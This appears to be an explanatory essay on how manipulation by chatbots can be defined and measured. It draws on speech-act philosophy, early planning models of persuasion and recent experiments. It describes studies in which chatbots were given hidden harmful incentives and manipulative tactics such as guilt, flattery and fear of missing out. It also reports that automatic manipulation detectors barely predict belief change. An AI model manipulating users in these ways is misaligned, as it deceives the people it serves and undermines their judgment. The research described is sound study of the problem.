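# Defining and measuring manipulation by conversational AI

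## What would it mean for a chatbot to manipulate someone?

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, are computer programs that reply in ordinary language to what a person types or says. People ask them for advice about money, health, work and relationships, and the replies can shape what users believe and do. Manipulating someone, in the rough everyday sense, means influencing their beliefs or choices unfairly but without force. Philosophers, lawyers and AI developers have tried to define manipulation by machines more precisely, and experimenters have tried to measure it.

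Three users, one careful, one hurried and one wary, might each ask a chatbot whether to move their savings into a risky fund and be told, "People in your position who waited have regretted it." The careful user looks up how savers who moved their money and savers who waited have fared, and decides based on the figures. The hurried user feels that time is running out and invests that evening. The wary user suspects a sales pitch, likes the fund less than she did before asking, and leaves her money where it is.

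### Kinds of influence

Influence is the broadest term and covers any way of changing what a person believes, feels, wants or does. The chatbot's answer influenced all three users, including the wary one, because it left her less inclined toward the fund than she was before.

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any influence through communication. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) uses the word only for changing minds with reasons that people can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as something else. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) uses it for both reasoned persuasion and manipulation. The broad sense is more convenient for reading experiments, because it lets researchers report that a conversation persuaded people before anyone has decided whether it did so fairly.

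Rational persuasion uses reasons and evidence that the hearer can inspect and reject. The chatbot would have been attempting it if it had given the fund's returns over twenty years, its fees and its worst year, with a source for each. Its actual answer contains at most a hint of a reason, and the careful user had to turn that hint into something she could weigh.

Deception, on the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, means intentionally causing someone to hold a belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Deceiving requires success, so a user who never takes on the false belief has escaped it. It does not require a false statement. Some savers who waited surely did regret it, and the chatbot's sentence may well be true. If it leaves the hurried user thinking that waiting usually ends in regret, and that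 is false, then a true sentence has done the work of a lie. Philosophers call this a palter. (The definition also requires an intention, and whether a chatbot can have one is a dispute of its own.)

Coercion works on a person's options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives the conditions that the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1969. Roughly, one party tries to keep another from making a choice by credibly claiming that it will make that choice less desirable, and the claim is part of why the other decides against it. A chatbot that threatened to freeze the account of anyone who stayed put would meet these conditions. The savings answer does not come close to meeting them, because regret is not a penalty that the chatbot imposes.

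Manipulation is influence that works through a fault in how it engages the hearer's judgment. Accounts differ on whether that fault is hiddenness, trickery, pressure or something else. El-Sayed and colleagues say the fault is misrepresenting information, or exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (the shortcuts people use to decide quickly), in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, contrasts reasons that a person can consciously evaluate with influence that often works covertly and bypasses that evaluation.

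The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with a list of tactics a person might try when reasons have failed to persuade someone: exaggerating the advantages of the preferred choice, inducing guilt, predicting that friends will disapprove, or fixing attention on some feared feature of the alternative and heightening the fear. The chatbot's savings answer looks much like the last tactic, since it appeals to the user's fear of regret and offers nothing else. But the entry adds that whether a tactic counts as manipulation may depend on details not yet specified, and the savings example leaves out such details too. If most savers in the user's position do report regret, the answer could be a fair but clumsily worded warning.

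Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, places manipulation alongside rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, calls distinguishing it from related forms of influence "both important and difficult". Part of the difficulty is that these forms of influence can occur together. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for the health benefits of exercise but also body-shames the same client. They concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice.

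### A belief as a number

To measure how much a conversation changes a belief, researchers need to express the belief as a number. A common method is to have people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement), with 50 meaning neither. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment very close to the savings case. One of the questions participants could bring to a chatbot was "Should I start investing?" Before and after that conversation, they rated the statement that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial. The researchers chose a slider over a short row of boxes because a slider registers small shifts, and because with only a few boxes many people start in the top or bottom one and have no room to move.

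A rating of 70 shows how far the person says they agree with the statement, not that they think the fund has a 70% chance of doing well. The same scale can also record other measures of belief. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran a finance experiment at Google DeepMind, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, in which participants divided a hypothetical sum ($1,000 in the American version) between a steady fund and a riskier one. The proportion they chose was used as a measure of their belief about the best investment. To illustrate what a 10-point shift feels like, Simon describes a person mildly against beer who talks to a barman and leaves lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine.

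Suppose all three savers start at 40 on the statement that the risky fund is a good place for their money. Afterwards, the careful user, who has read the figures, and the hurried user are both at 55, while the wary user is at 25. The average rises by only 5 points, even though each saver moved by 15. A researcher would also want a comparable control group that saw something else or nothing, since people can change their minds about money for reasons unrelated to a chatbot.

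### What a conversation adds to an advertisement

If a bank printed the chatbot's sentence on a poster, every passer-by would read the same words and know that somebody wanted to sell them something, and a regulator could read it too. A chatbot, by contrast, can answer when the careful user asks which people regretted waiting and how much waiting lost them, and it can adapt to what users tell it. If the hurried user mentions that he is ten years from retirement, the next message can dwell on those ten years. El-Sayed and colleagues give this real-time adjustment as one reason to treat the risk as new. Their other two reasons are that long exchanges allow persuasion to proceed in steps too small to notice, and that no human reviews the vast number of conversations.

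Conversation itself seems to add some persuasive force. Simon describes a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and others, with more than 42,000 British participants. In it, conversations on political topics shifted attitudes about 41% to 52% more than single static messages did, depending on the model.

An operator can also give a chatbot a goal that the user does not see, usually in the system prompt, the instructions supplied before the conversation starts. Akbulut and colleagues told participants in their finance experiment that they were testing an AI-driven investment platform, while the system prompt directed the model to argue for one of the two funds. Shen and colleagues also gave many of their chatbots hidden incentives, such as a commercial one for the investing question. A person who asks for advice may have no reason to suspect a motive, unlike someone reading an advertisement.

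Some evidence suggests that most people do not notice when a chatbot is manipulating them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, compared a neutral chatbot with two that had manipulative aims, one of which was also given psychological strategies. In the financial scenarios, 13% of the people who talked to the manipulative chatbot without these strategies reported signs of influence, such as an ulterior motive, compared with 29% for the one with them and none for the neutral chatbot. The study had only 233 participants in six groups, so these percentages are rough.

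### Why neither the words nor the effect settles the matter

All three users of the savings chatbot read the same answer, but it affected them differently, so the transcript alone may not show whether the chatbot manipulated any of them. Philosophers of language have long explained such differences by separating what a speaker does in saying something from what the speaker brings about by saying it.

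People's responses to real financial advice vary in the same way. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employed adults in South Korea to allocate a hypothetical pension balance, then gave each of them one of two fixed AI-generated recommendations, one aggressive and one conservative. Of the participants, 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of those who did moved toward the recommendation, making about half of the adjustment it suggested. The other 19% changed nothing, and around 4% of all participants made changes that did not move them toward the advice. Overall, the difference between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. A fixed text can therefore have a clear average effect even when it is hard to predict how any one reader will respond. In the conversations that Shen and colleagues recorded,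 the typical change in belief was close to zero, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was about 22 points. The wording differed between conversations, though, so differences among listeners alone do not account for that spread.

The size of the effect says just as little about how it came about. The careful user and the hurried user each moved 15 points, she because she had checked the figures and he because he felt rushed, and the slider reads 55 for both. Choi and colleagues found something that points the same way. They attached a short rationale to some of the recommendations, at random, and it made no detectable difference to how much of the advice got through. If people follow advice to about the same extent with and without reasons attached, the extent to which they follow it cannot show that reasons were what moved them. Akbulut and colleagues make allowance for this in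 the name of their main measure. Where they define it they call it "persuasive efficacy", and they explain in a footnote that they did not choose "manipulative efficacy" there because a change of mind after a conversation may owe something to manipulative cues and something to ordinary persuasion. (They do not keep to this, and elsewhere in the same paper they use "manipulative efficacy" as well.)

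Outcomes do not help much in deciding whether a chatbot manipulated someone, either. The fund may double in value and the hurried user may retire early. Manipulation sometimes benefits its target, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the ethics of manipulation points out, but most people still find it implausible that the benefit removes everything that was wrong with it. The wary user lost nothing, and if the answer was an attempt to manipulate her, it failed. Akbulut and colleagues would still count the attempt as a process harm, a wrong in the manner of influence, which they distinguish from outcome harm, the damage done by the resulting belief or action.

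### Two questions that constrain each other

Studying manipulation by chatbots requires a definition of what makes influence manipulative, and observable evidence of whether such influence took place and how much effect it had. An experiment with a good control condition can establish whether a conversation influenced people, at least on average, but it can't establish whether the influence was manipulative until someone has defined manipulation.

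The definition of manipulation determines what a researcher has to record. If manipulation is wrong because it is hidden, she must find out what the hurried user knew about the chatbot's goal, and his position on the slider is irrelevant. If it is wrong because it puts pressure on him, she needs to know whether he felt rushed and whether the chatbot's answer caused that. If it is wrong because of the aim behind the influence, the best evidence may be in the system prompt, and she could in principle judge the case without meeting him. This is also why some researchers count how often manipulative tactics occur in a model's replies (its propensity) separately from how much the replies sway people (its efficacy).

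Some definitions of manipulation are hard to test because they depend on something researchers cannot observe or are not allowed to cause. Akbulut and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act as prohibiting certain manipulative practices only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. They point out that inflicting real harm on participants would be indefensible, so their experiments use low-level, ostensible harm as an indicator of serious harm. Definitions that depend on covertness are also hard to test, because people who did not notice an influence cannot reliably report it.

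Researchers may instead be tempted to narrow the definition of manipulation to what they can easily measure. Appeals to fear, for example, are fairly easy to count, but the count would include an honest warning that the fund could lose half its value and miss a reply that leaves out the fees.

The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation describes a similar link between what manipulation is and why it is wrong. An answer to the first question limits the possible answers to the second, and if the two together have implausible implications, one or both may need adjusting. The same is true of a definition of manipulation and a test for it. If together they imply that a truthful risk warning manipulates every saver it frightens, at least one of them is mistaken, but the result alone doesn't show which.

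## Why do words settle what is promised but not what is believed?

A bank adviser who tells a customer "I promise to refund your fee" has made a promise, even if she never intends to pay. The customer has to hear her and understand what she is doing, but he doesn't have to trust her. If she tells him "I convince you that this fund is safe", she has not convinced him of anything. Austin (1962), in *How to Do Things with Words*, traced differences of this kind to three acts that a speaker performs with a single utterance. (J. O. Urmson edited the book from the notes for lectures that J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher, gave at Harvard in 1955.)

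### Three acts in one utterance

In Austin's example, a man says "Shoot her!" His locutionary act is saying those words with their usual sense and with "her" referring to a particular woman. His illocutionary act is what he does in saying them, such as urging, advising or ordering the listener to shoot. His perlocutionary act is what he brings about by saying them, such as persuading the listener to shoot. We can know what he said and that it was an order without knowing whether anyone fired.

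Austin held that illocutionary acts, unlike perlocutionary acts, are conventional. His rough test is whether a speaker can make the act explicit with a formula that names it. "I warn you that" passes, while "I convince you that" and "I alarm you that" fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* applies the test to urging and persuading, which are easier to confuse. A person can urge you to shut the door by saying "I urge you to shut the door", but in no circumstances can she persuade you by saying "I persuade you to shut the door". In *A Plea for Perlocutions*, Kaufmann discusses the philosopher Stanley Cavell's remark that if a formula like "I persuade you" worked, it would turn speech into a form of magic.

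The test does not work in every case. To Austin, insinuating seems to involve some convention, yet nobody can say "I insinuate that". He also tries a grammatical test, contrasting "In saying I would shoot him I was threatening him" with "By saying I would shoot him I alarmed him", but decides that "in" and "by" are not a reliable way to sort the cases.

Austin accepts that illocutionary acts have effects. To warn an audience, a speaker must get it to hear the words and take them as a warning, which Austin calls securing uptake. After a ship is named the *Queen Elizabeth*, calling her the *Generalissimo Stalin* is out of order, and an order invites obedience by convention. The adviser's obligation to pay the refund is also a conventional effect, and Austin counts it as part of the promise. The customer's relief and his decision to stay with the bank are not part of the promise.

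Austin concludes that a judge who hears the words should be able to decide which locutionary and illocutionary acts the speaker performed, but not which perlocutionary acts were achieved. A researcher reading a chatbot transcript is in the same position. She may be able to tell that a reply was worded as a warning or a recommendation, but she needs evidence from outside the transcript to learn whether the user believed it.

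### Almost any words, almost any effect

Austin points out that one person can convince another that a woman is an adulteress by asking the woman whether it was not her handkerchief in X's bedroom. Stating that the handkerchief was hers might work just as well. The question is addressed to the woman and asserts nothing, yet it changes the mind of someone else who hears it. Austin claims more generally that, in sufficiently special circumstances, almost any perlocutionary act can be performed by any utterance, whether or not the speaker calculated the effect.

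Austin's claim is about what an utterance could do in some situation or other, and it leaves open what the utterance will usually do in ordinary ones. Akhimien (2010), in *Perlocution*, passes on an example from the 1970s in which a man on a lonely forest path, believing himself alone, says "Good evening" in a horrible voice and terrifies someone within earshot. No convention of English makes "Good evening" frightening, and at a bus stop at noon it would frighten hardly anyone.

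Speakers also sometimes fail at what they attempt, or cause effects they didn't intend. Austin therefore distinguishes attempting an act from achieving it, and intended effects from unintended ones. Both distinctions are needed to describe the case of the wary saver, whom the chatbot's line put off the fund. If the line was a sales pitch, the attempt to persuade failed and the line had an unintended effect.

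Austin also distinguishes the object of a perlocutionary act from its sequel. The object of a warning is to alert someone. If the speaker can say only "I tried to warn him but only succeeded in alarming him", the alarm is a sequel. Austin says that surprising, upsetting or humiliating someone always involves a sequel rather than an object, because no illocutionary formula corresponds to these acts. People do humiliate each other on purpose, so Akhimien can't be quite right to read the distinction as one between intended and unintended effects. An object seems to belong to a type of speech act, as alerting belongs to warning, whatever a particular speaker intends.

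On this scheme, manipulating someone looks more like humiliating them than like warning them. Nobody manipulates a saver by announcing "I manipulate you into buying this fund", and no type of speech act has manipulation as its standard object. A manipulator has to use acts that have respectable objects of their own, such as informing, advising, asking and warning. This is one reason naming the illocutionary act in a transcript does little to show whether manipulation took place.

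### Intentions that work in the open

Austin claimed that all illocutionary acts are conventional. Strawson (1964), in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, accepts this only for acts such as bringing in a verdict, giving a batsman out or redoubling at bridge, which could not exist without the rules of a court or a game. Someone who says to a skater "The ice over there is very thin" may well be warning him, but no convention need make it a warning beyond those that give the words their meaning. Similarly, "Don't go" can be an entreaty even though the speaker follows no set procedure for entreating.

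Strawson thinks that such acts depend on a special kind of intention. He starts from the philosopher H. P. Grice's 1957 analysis of what it is to mean something by an utterance, and adds a condition to it. On the amended version the speaker must intend:

1. to produce a certain response in the hearer;
2. that the hearer recognise intention 1;
3. that this recognition be at least part of the hearer's reason for responding;
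4. that the hearer recognise intention 2.

The person warning the skater wants him to be on his guard. She also wants him to recognize that she wants this, and she expects that recognition to help put him on his guard. She has no reason to hide any of this from him.

Intention 4 is needed to exclude a case that meets Grice's three conditions. A man arranges convincing-looking evidence for some claim where a woman is bound to see it. He knows she is watching and that she doesn't realise he knows. She can tell the evidence isn't genuine, but she infers that he wants her to believe the claim, and she believes it because she assumes he would only want that if it were true. He intended every step, so he had intentions 1 to 3. Yet he has not told her anything, because he has hidden from her that he meant her to realise what he was trying to do.

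Strawson says that the intentions behind an illocutionary act have "essential avowability", meaning that the speaker could admit them without spoiling the act. He uses this to explain why showing off and insinuating are not illocutionary acts. Someone who shows off wants admiration, but is likely to get disgust instead if the audience notices that wish. Someone who insinuates wants the audience to suspect the intention but not to be sure of it.

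The analysis does not fit every illocutionary act. As Strawson admits, a jury bringing in a verdict is not trying to get a particular response from a particular listener, and a clerk who gives out information may not care whether anybody accepts it. Kaufmann objects that Strawson shows only that formulas such as "I warn you" behave like conventions. He would keep Austin's word "conventional" in the weaker sense that an illocutionary verb sets the range of replies it invites, as a question invites an answer. Neither Strawson nor Kaufmann thinks that convention guarantees belief. A bridge player's redoubling cannot fail if it follows the rules and the others understand it, but the skater can understand the warning and still skate on.

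Manipulation often requires an intention that the hearer does not recognise, the reverse of what Strawson describes. Suppose the bank adviser earns a commission on the risky fund and tells the customer, truthfully, that many savers who waited regretted it. She openly intends him to believe this. She also intends him to buy the fund. On Strawson's analysis, this further aim is part of what she is doing in speaking but not part of her illocutionary act, so a complete account of that act would leave out the commission.

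Further aims of this sort are usually harmless. Someone may mention that it is raining in the hope that a friend will take an umbrella, and nothing goes wrong if the friend guesses this. But the customer who learns about the adviser's commission may well discount what she told him. Recognising her aim would weaken its effect, as it does with showing off. Whether an aim depends on concealment is therefore a useful question to ask about a suspicious conversation, but it is a poor definition of manipulation. A friend planning a surprise party also depends on concealment, and a relative may use guilt openly.

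### Does the speaker cause the effect?

After Austin, few theorists studied perlocution. In 1973 the philosopher Ted Cohen argued that some perlocutionary effects are tied closely enough to particular illocutions to deserve as much attention from philosophers. According to Akhimien, Gu could find only four articles on perlocution twenty years later, compared with thousands on locution and illocution. Gu thought the subject had reached an impasse and blamed the assumption that the speaker causes the effect. If I tell you to leave the room and you leave, the leaving is something you do. Gu concluded, in a passage Akhimien quotes, that perlocution is "a joint endeavour" and that the relation between the speaker's acts and the hearer's response is "anything but causal".

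Gu's best example is a warning that an earthquake is imminent. A hearer who takes the speaker for a doomsday prophet, and does not believe in prophets, will react differently from one who knows that the speaker is an expert seismologist. The words are the same in both cases, so the reaction must depend partly on the hearer's other beliefs.

Kissine (2008), in *Locutionary, Illocutionary, Perlocutionary*, defends the causal view using Donald Davidson's philosophy of action. When someone votes by raising a hand, raising the hand and voting are two descriptions of one event. The second description depends on an institution, since raising a hand in a supermarket is not voting. When Gavrilo Princip killed Archduke Ferdinand, there were two events, because he pulled a trigger and this caused a death, and no institution was needed. Illocutionary acts resemble the vote, and perlocutionary acts resemble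 the killing. Kissine replies to Gu's objection that one person's act can cause another person's action without contradiction, since Princip's shot caused the First World War and the events that make up a war are actions.

This reply seems right. The earthquake example shows that the effect of a warning depends on the hearer, and causes generally depend on the conditions in which they operate. Even Akhimien, who sympathises with Gu, notes that the utterance remains a cause in Gu's own examples. But Gu's point still matters for manipulation. The chatbot's sentence was a cause of both the careful saver's and the hurried saver's change of mind, so anyone who wants to say that the chatbot manipulated only the hurried saver has to describe what each of them did with the sentence.

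Kissine thinks the real difficulty is deciding which effects to count. Akhimien repeats a story in which an advertisement for Dettol, a disinfectant, so infuriates a reader that he slams down the newspaper, breaks his favourite glass, cuts himself clearing it up and perhaps wrecks his car on the way to buy a bandage. It would be odd to say that the advertiser wrecked the car. Akhimien would count only effects that come directly from the hearer's understanding of the illocutionary act in its context, which include the reader's fury but not the events that followed.

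That rule is too strict for studying manipulation. Kissine lists effects that do not depend on the speaker's message. A tone of voice can reveal anger to someone who has not understood a word, and during the Second World War the sound of German alone could frighten people who overheard it. If a chatbot's warm manner leads a user to lower his guard, the warmth may have affected him without his understanding it as any particular speech act. Kissine's wider class includes such cases because it covers effects on people who perceive the utterance as sounds, as words or as an act of some kind.

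### Seeking agreement or seeking a result

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas drew a related distinction between communicative and strategic action. In communicative action, people reason together to reach a shared understanding. In strategic action, one party tries to get a particular result from the other, and agreement matters only if it helps. Strategic action can be open, as in haggling over a price. But when a speaker pursues a result while pretending to seek agreement, the case comes close to what Strawson's account excludes, because the hearer would respond differently if the speaker's aim were plain.

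*I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) applies Habermas's idea of communicative action to language models. The researchers used 13,504 posts on social and political topics from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. A poster who changes their mind awards a symbol called a delta to the comment responsible. All the posts date from before 2016, so no language model could have written the human comments. The researchers gave each post to three models (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, none current by 2026) and told each model it had one chance to change the poster's view. Automatic classifiers then scored the texts for nine "social dimensions", including knowledge, trust, similarity, support and conflict.

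Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust, often by opening with a phrase like the one in the paper's title. Trust was the second rarest dimension in human comments that had earned a delta. Those comments had 84% higher odds of conveying knowledge, and 58% higher odds of conveying similarity, than human comments without a delta. The models were less likely than the successful human commenters to convey either.

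In a smaller follow-up, crowdworkers compared 100 pairs of arguments, each containing a human comment that had earned a delta and a reply from GPT-3.5-turbo. Asked which was more likely to change the poster's view, a majority chose the model's reply in 83% of cases. But the human comment in every pair had already changed the poster's mind, and the poster never saw the model's reply. Like Austin's judge, the workers were guessing at a perlocutionary effect from the words alone, and the researchers acknowledge that they could only speculate. The result is good evidence that the model's replies looked more persuasive to the workers, but much weaker evidence that the replies would have persuaded anyone.

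The study also can't distinguish communicative from strategic action, the contrast in Habermas that would bear on manipulation. Dönmez and Falenska call the nine dimensions "illocutionary intents", but several, such as similarity and fun, would fail Austin's test, since nobody performs similarity by declaring it. More importantly, someone can say "I understand your perspective" to begin a sincere attempt to reach agreement or, just as easily, to lower someone's resistance, and a classifier that detects the phrase gives both uses the same score.

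### Effects without conventions

Manipulation depends on how sentences affect people's beliefs and choices, and on Austin's account no convention connects a sentence to the beliefs it produces. This doesn't prevent manipulation from being defined or measured, because effects that don't depend on convention can be defined and measured too. A sleeping pill, for example, doesn't work by convention, and the same dose can put one patient to sleep, do nothing for a second and agitate a third. Pharmacologists can still define a sedative, and they can compare people who took the pill with people who took a dummy to measure its average effect and how widely patients vary.

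Speech shows regularities of this kind too. In the South Korean pension experiment, most readers of a fixed piece of advice moved in the direction it recommended, although no rule of language obliged them to. Kaufmann makes the same point with an example instead of an experiment. A foolhardy person warned that it is dangerous to jump from a second-storey window into the snow may jump because of the warning, but speakers can reasonably expect a certain range of reactions. He argues that there would be no study of rhetoric if perlocutionary effects were entirely a matter of luck.

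The comparison with a drug has limits. Austin held that words cause effects in a different sense from physical pressure, because they work through the conventions of language and one person's influence on another. The effect of the earthquake warning depends on who gives it, whereas a pill does much the same thing in the body whoever hands it over. A sales line may also stop working on people once they learn to recognise it. Measured effects of speech are therefore likely to hold only for particular kinds of listener in particular situations, and to go out of date. Researchers can still measure these effects, but they have reason to report who took part in each experiment and when.

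A sedative is also easier to define than manipulation, because it can be defined by its effect on patients alone. A definition of manipulation must also specify what is wrong with the influence. The comparison with sedatives removes one objection to defining manipulation, but it doesn't provide the definition.

The sceptical argument is partly right, because no list of sentences can define manipulation. Austin's handkerchief example shows why. It echoes Shakespeare's *Othello*, in which Iago plants Desdemona's handkerchief in Cassio's lodging so that her husband will believe she has been unfaithful. Suppose Iago asks her, in Othello's hearing, "Wasn't that your handkerchief in Cassio's room?" An honest friend who had found the handkerchief there could ask the same question, and Othello might be just as convinced. A list of manipulative sentences would have to include the question because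 of Iago and leave it out because of the friend. A longer or more precise list would not help, because the two speakers use the same words but differ in what they know and what they are trying to do.

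## Can anyone predict what an utterance will do to a belief?

Nobody can tell from a sentence alone whether it will convince a particular hearer, but a theory that also considered what the speaker and hearer believe might predict this. By the late 1970s, computer scientists were trying to write such theories because a program that talks to people has to choose what to say.

### Planning to be believed

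Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, treated speaking as one more action that a planner can take to reach a goal. They described each action by its preconditions, which must hold before anyone can perform it, and its effects, which hold afterwards. To walk out of a room, for example, a person must first be in it, and afterwards she is outside it. The planner works backwards from the goal by picking an action that would produce it and, if that action's preconditions don't hold yet, looking for earlier actions that would produce them.

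Two of their actions, INFORM and CONVINCE, concern belief. In the first version of the theory, with P standing for any statement, they work like this:

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| INFORM | The speaker believes P | The hearer believes that the speaker believes P |
| CONVINCE | The hearer believes that the speaker believes P | The hearer believes P |

Suppose the bank adviser thinks the risky fund is a good place for savings and wants a customer to think so too. This example uses the adviser rather than the chatbot because nobody doubts that she has beliefs. CONVINCE would give the customer that belief, but it requires him to think that she holds it herself. INFORM would make him think so, and it requires only that she hold the belief and want to perform INFORM. She meets both conditions, so the plan is complete, and she tells him that the fund is a good place for his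 savings.

Cohen and Perrault deliberately gave INFORM a modest effect. They held that speakers cannot influence hearers' beliefs directly, and that a speaker has informed her hearers even if none of them believes her. CONVINCE is meant to account for belief, but the adviser does nothing further to perform it. Once the customer thinks that the adviser believes in the fund, the definition adds that the customer believes in it too. If the careful, the hurried and the wary saver all thought the adviser was sincere, then under CONVINCE all three would believe in the fund. But the careful saver wants to see the figures first, and the wary saver may think that the adviser has been misled by her own bank's brochure.

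Cohen and Perrault call this precondition "clearly not sufficient". They suggest that the hearer may also need to know the speaker's reasons, and the reasons for those reasons, back to something they both already accept. A definition like that would suit the careful saver, but Cohen and Perrault did not work it out. They also concede in a footnote that, under their definition of CONVINCE, a liar can come to believe his own lie. After he tells someone P and sees that she is convinced, he thinks that she believes P, and CONVINCE requires nothing more for him to believe it too.

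Hearers also infer things that the speaker did not state. Someone who hears "Ask Tom to tell me where the key is" infers that the speaker thinks Tom knows. Cohen and Perrault call this a side effect and hold that nobody can specify side effects in advance, because they depend on what the hearer thinks the speaker is planning. If the adviser asks "When would you like to move your savings?", the hurried saver may infer that moving them is normal, while the wary saver may infer that the adviser has a sales target to meet.

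The theory also treats belief as all or nothing, so it cannot describe, let alone predict, a saver's belief moving from 40 to 55 on a 100-point scale. Cohen and Perrault list degrees of belief among the things a more accurate model would need.

### Belief unless something blocks it

Perrault later tried a different logic in *An Application of Default Logic to Speech Act Theory*. (The website of SRI, a research institute, lists it under the volume's editors, Cohen, Morgan and Pollack, and dates it 2003.) He complained that earlier approaches paid too little attention to how people's state of mind after an utterance depends on their state of mind before it. Default logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter devised, lets us draw conclusions that stand unless something contradicts them. If we are told that Tweety is a bird, we conclude by default that Tweety can fly, and we withdraw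 that conclusion if we learn that Tweety is a penguin.

Perrault's default rules cover how people adopt beliefs, how they observe actions, and how the form of a sentence relates to the attitude it conveys. By default, a saver who hears the adviser recommend the fund concludes that she believes in it, unless he thinks she is joking or lying. He then adopts the belief himself by default, unless it contradicts something he already believes. The hurried saver has no view about the fund, so both defaults apply. The wary saver suspects a sales pitch, so he does not conclude that the adviser believes in the fund.

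Rules like these improve on CONVINCE because they predict different effects on different hearers. Under them, an ordinary liar doesn't convince himself, since he already believes the opposite of what he said. But a bluffer who has no opinion either way might. He says the fund is safe, notices that the customer believes him, has no belief that contradicts it, and so by default comes to believe it too.

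Predicting an utterance's effect is harder when the hearer already disagrees with the speaker. If a contrary belief always blocked the new one, nobody could talk a saver out of a mistake, but if it never did, savers would change their minds whenever an adviser spoke. Real hearers fall somewhere in between, and a rule that can only admit or block a belief leaves out how strong a reason it takes to change someone's mind. Perrault calls his proposal "a limited solution" to the problem of belief revision. Even where such rules fit, applying them requires knowing what the hearer already believes.

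### Hearers who draw their own conclusions

*How to change a person's mind* (Field and Ramsay, 2006) compares two planners. Rob is a tea-making robot, and the cups he moves have no opinions about where they should go. John wants Sally to believe that he is kind. He can give her chocolate, compliment her or lend her his credit card, but he cannot directly make her believe it, and she might draw several different conclusions from any of these acts.

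Field and Ramsay wrote a program that plans what a speaker, John, will say to a hearer, Sally. It works out what Sally would infer from an utterance, given what John thinks she believes, instead of assigning the utterance a fixed effect such as "the hearer believes P". In one scenario, John and Sally have been bird-watching for hours and have seen only pigeons, and Sally is bored. When another pigeon lands, John says, "There's an albatross!" For this to cheer her up, Sally must think they both know it is false. She must then infer that he is openly breaking the rule against saying false things, one of Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation, and that he is joking. If she couldn't tell an albatross from a pigeon, she might simply believe him.

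In another scenario, a huge bird lands and John, who isn't sure what it is, says "There's a dodo!" to impress Sally. She knows it is a buzzard, so instead of being impressed, she concludes that he is an unreliable source of information, though she still thinks he means well.

Field and Ramsay propose three strong predictors of how a hearer's beliefs will change: what she already thinks of the claim, whether she thinks the speaker is well disposed toward her, and whether she thinks he is reliable. They had written eight rules linking combinations of these to outcomes and expected to need many more. The predictors distinguish the savers quite well. The wary saver doubts the adviser's goodwill, while the hurried saver has no firm view of the fund and no particular reason to distrust the adviser. A speaker in the program can also exploit a hearer's trust. One rule lets John reason that Sally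 will take a statement as honest if she thinks him reliable and well disposed toward her, and he can use that rule to plan a lie.

All the program's predictions follow from rules that the researchers wrote. Sally cheers up at the albatross because one rule gives John the belief that funny remarks make her happy. Field and Ramsay illustrated the program with invented scenarios and did not test it on listeners. They showed in detail how an effect could depend on a hearer's inferences, but they had no way to find out how often real hearers draw those inferences, or how much their beliefs change when they do.

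### From rules to records

Marcu had already criticised such formal theories of perlocutionary effects in *Perlocutions: The Achilles' heel of speech act theory* (2000), arguing that researchers should base the study of language in use on data. The paper also introduces a formal theory meant to explain differences in persuasiveness, written in the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how each action changes the state of the world. Ten years later, Akhimien took up the phrase "Achilles' heel" and proposed that theorists rely on context instead of the speaker's intention, which is often indeterminate.

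Testing any of these requires records of what people believed before and after someone spoke to them. Shen and colleagues collected such records for 1,035 conversations between people and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and called the dataset and its taxonomy PUPPET. The participants lived in the United States and the United Kingdom and were 42 years old on average. Each picked an everyday question, filled in a questionnaire about themselves and exchanged five to ten messages with the model. They rated a related statement before and after the conversation.

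The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six versions of the chatbot. Two versions had a hidden harmful incentive, two had a hidden prosocial incentive, and two had no hidden incentive. In each pair, only one version used the participant's profile. If a participant felt lonely, for example, the harmful incentive might be to make that person dependent on the chatbot, and the prosocial incentive might be to offer real support. The instructions for all four versions with a hidden incentive included manipulative tactics from a list that included guilt, flattery and fear of missing out.

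Ratings changed by 15.7 points on average, counting rises and falls alike. A smaller repeat with 115 people and a different chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave 15.8.

### Do suspicious words predict a large effect?

Several research groups have built automatic judges to detect deception or manipulation in conversations. Shen and colleagues used GPT-4o to apply the prompts from four such projects to all 1,035 conversations. They then correlated each score with the size of the participant's belief change. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that knowing one quantity barely helps in guessing the other.

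Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04, none statistically distinguishable from zero. These included flags for manipulative language and ratings of how truthful or fair the chatbot was. The ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.137. With a sample this large, that is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too weak to be of much practical use.

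In a small validation sample, a language model's ratings of the conversations correlated at 0.57 with those of trained human annotators, so the models were not simply bad at reading them. People and models can agree fairly well about how a conversation looks, even though its appearance is a poor guide to how much the person's belief changed. This is another reason for caution about the crowdworkers' judgment that GPT-3.5-turbo's arguments were more likely to change a Reddit poster's mind.

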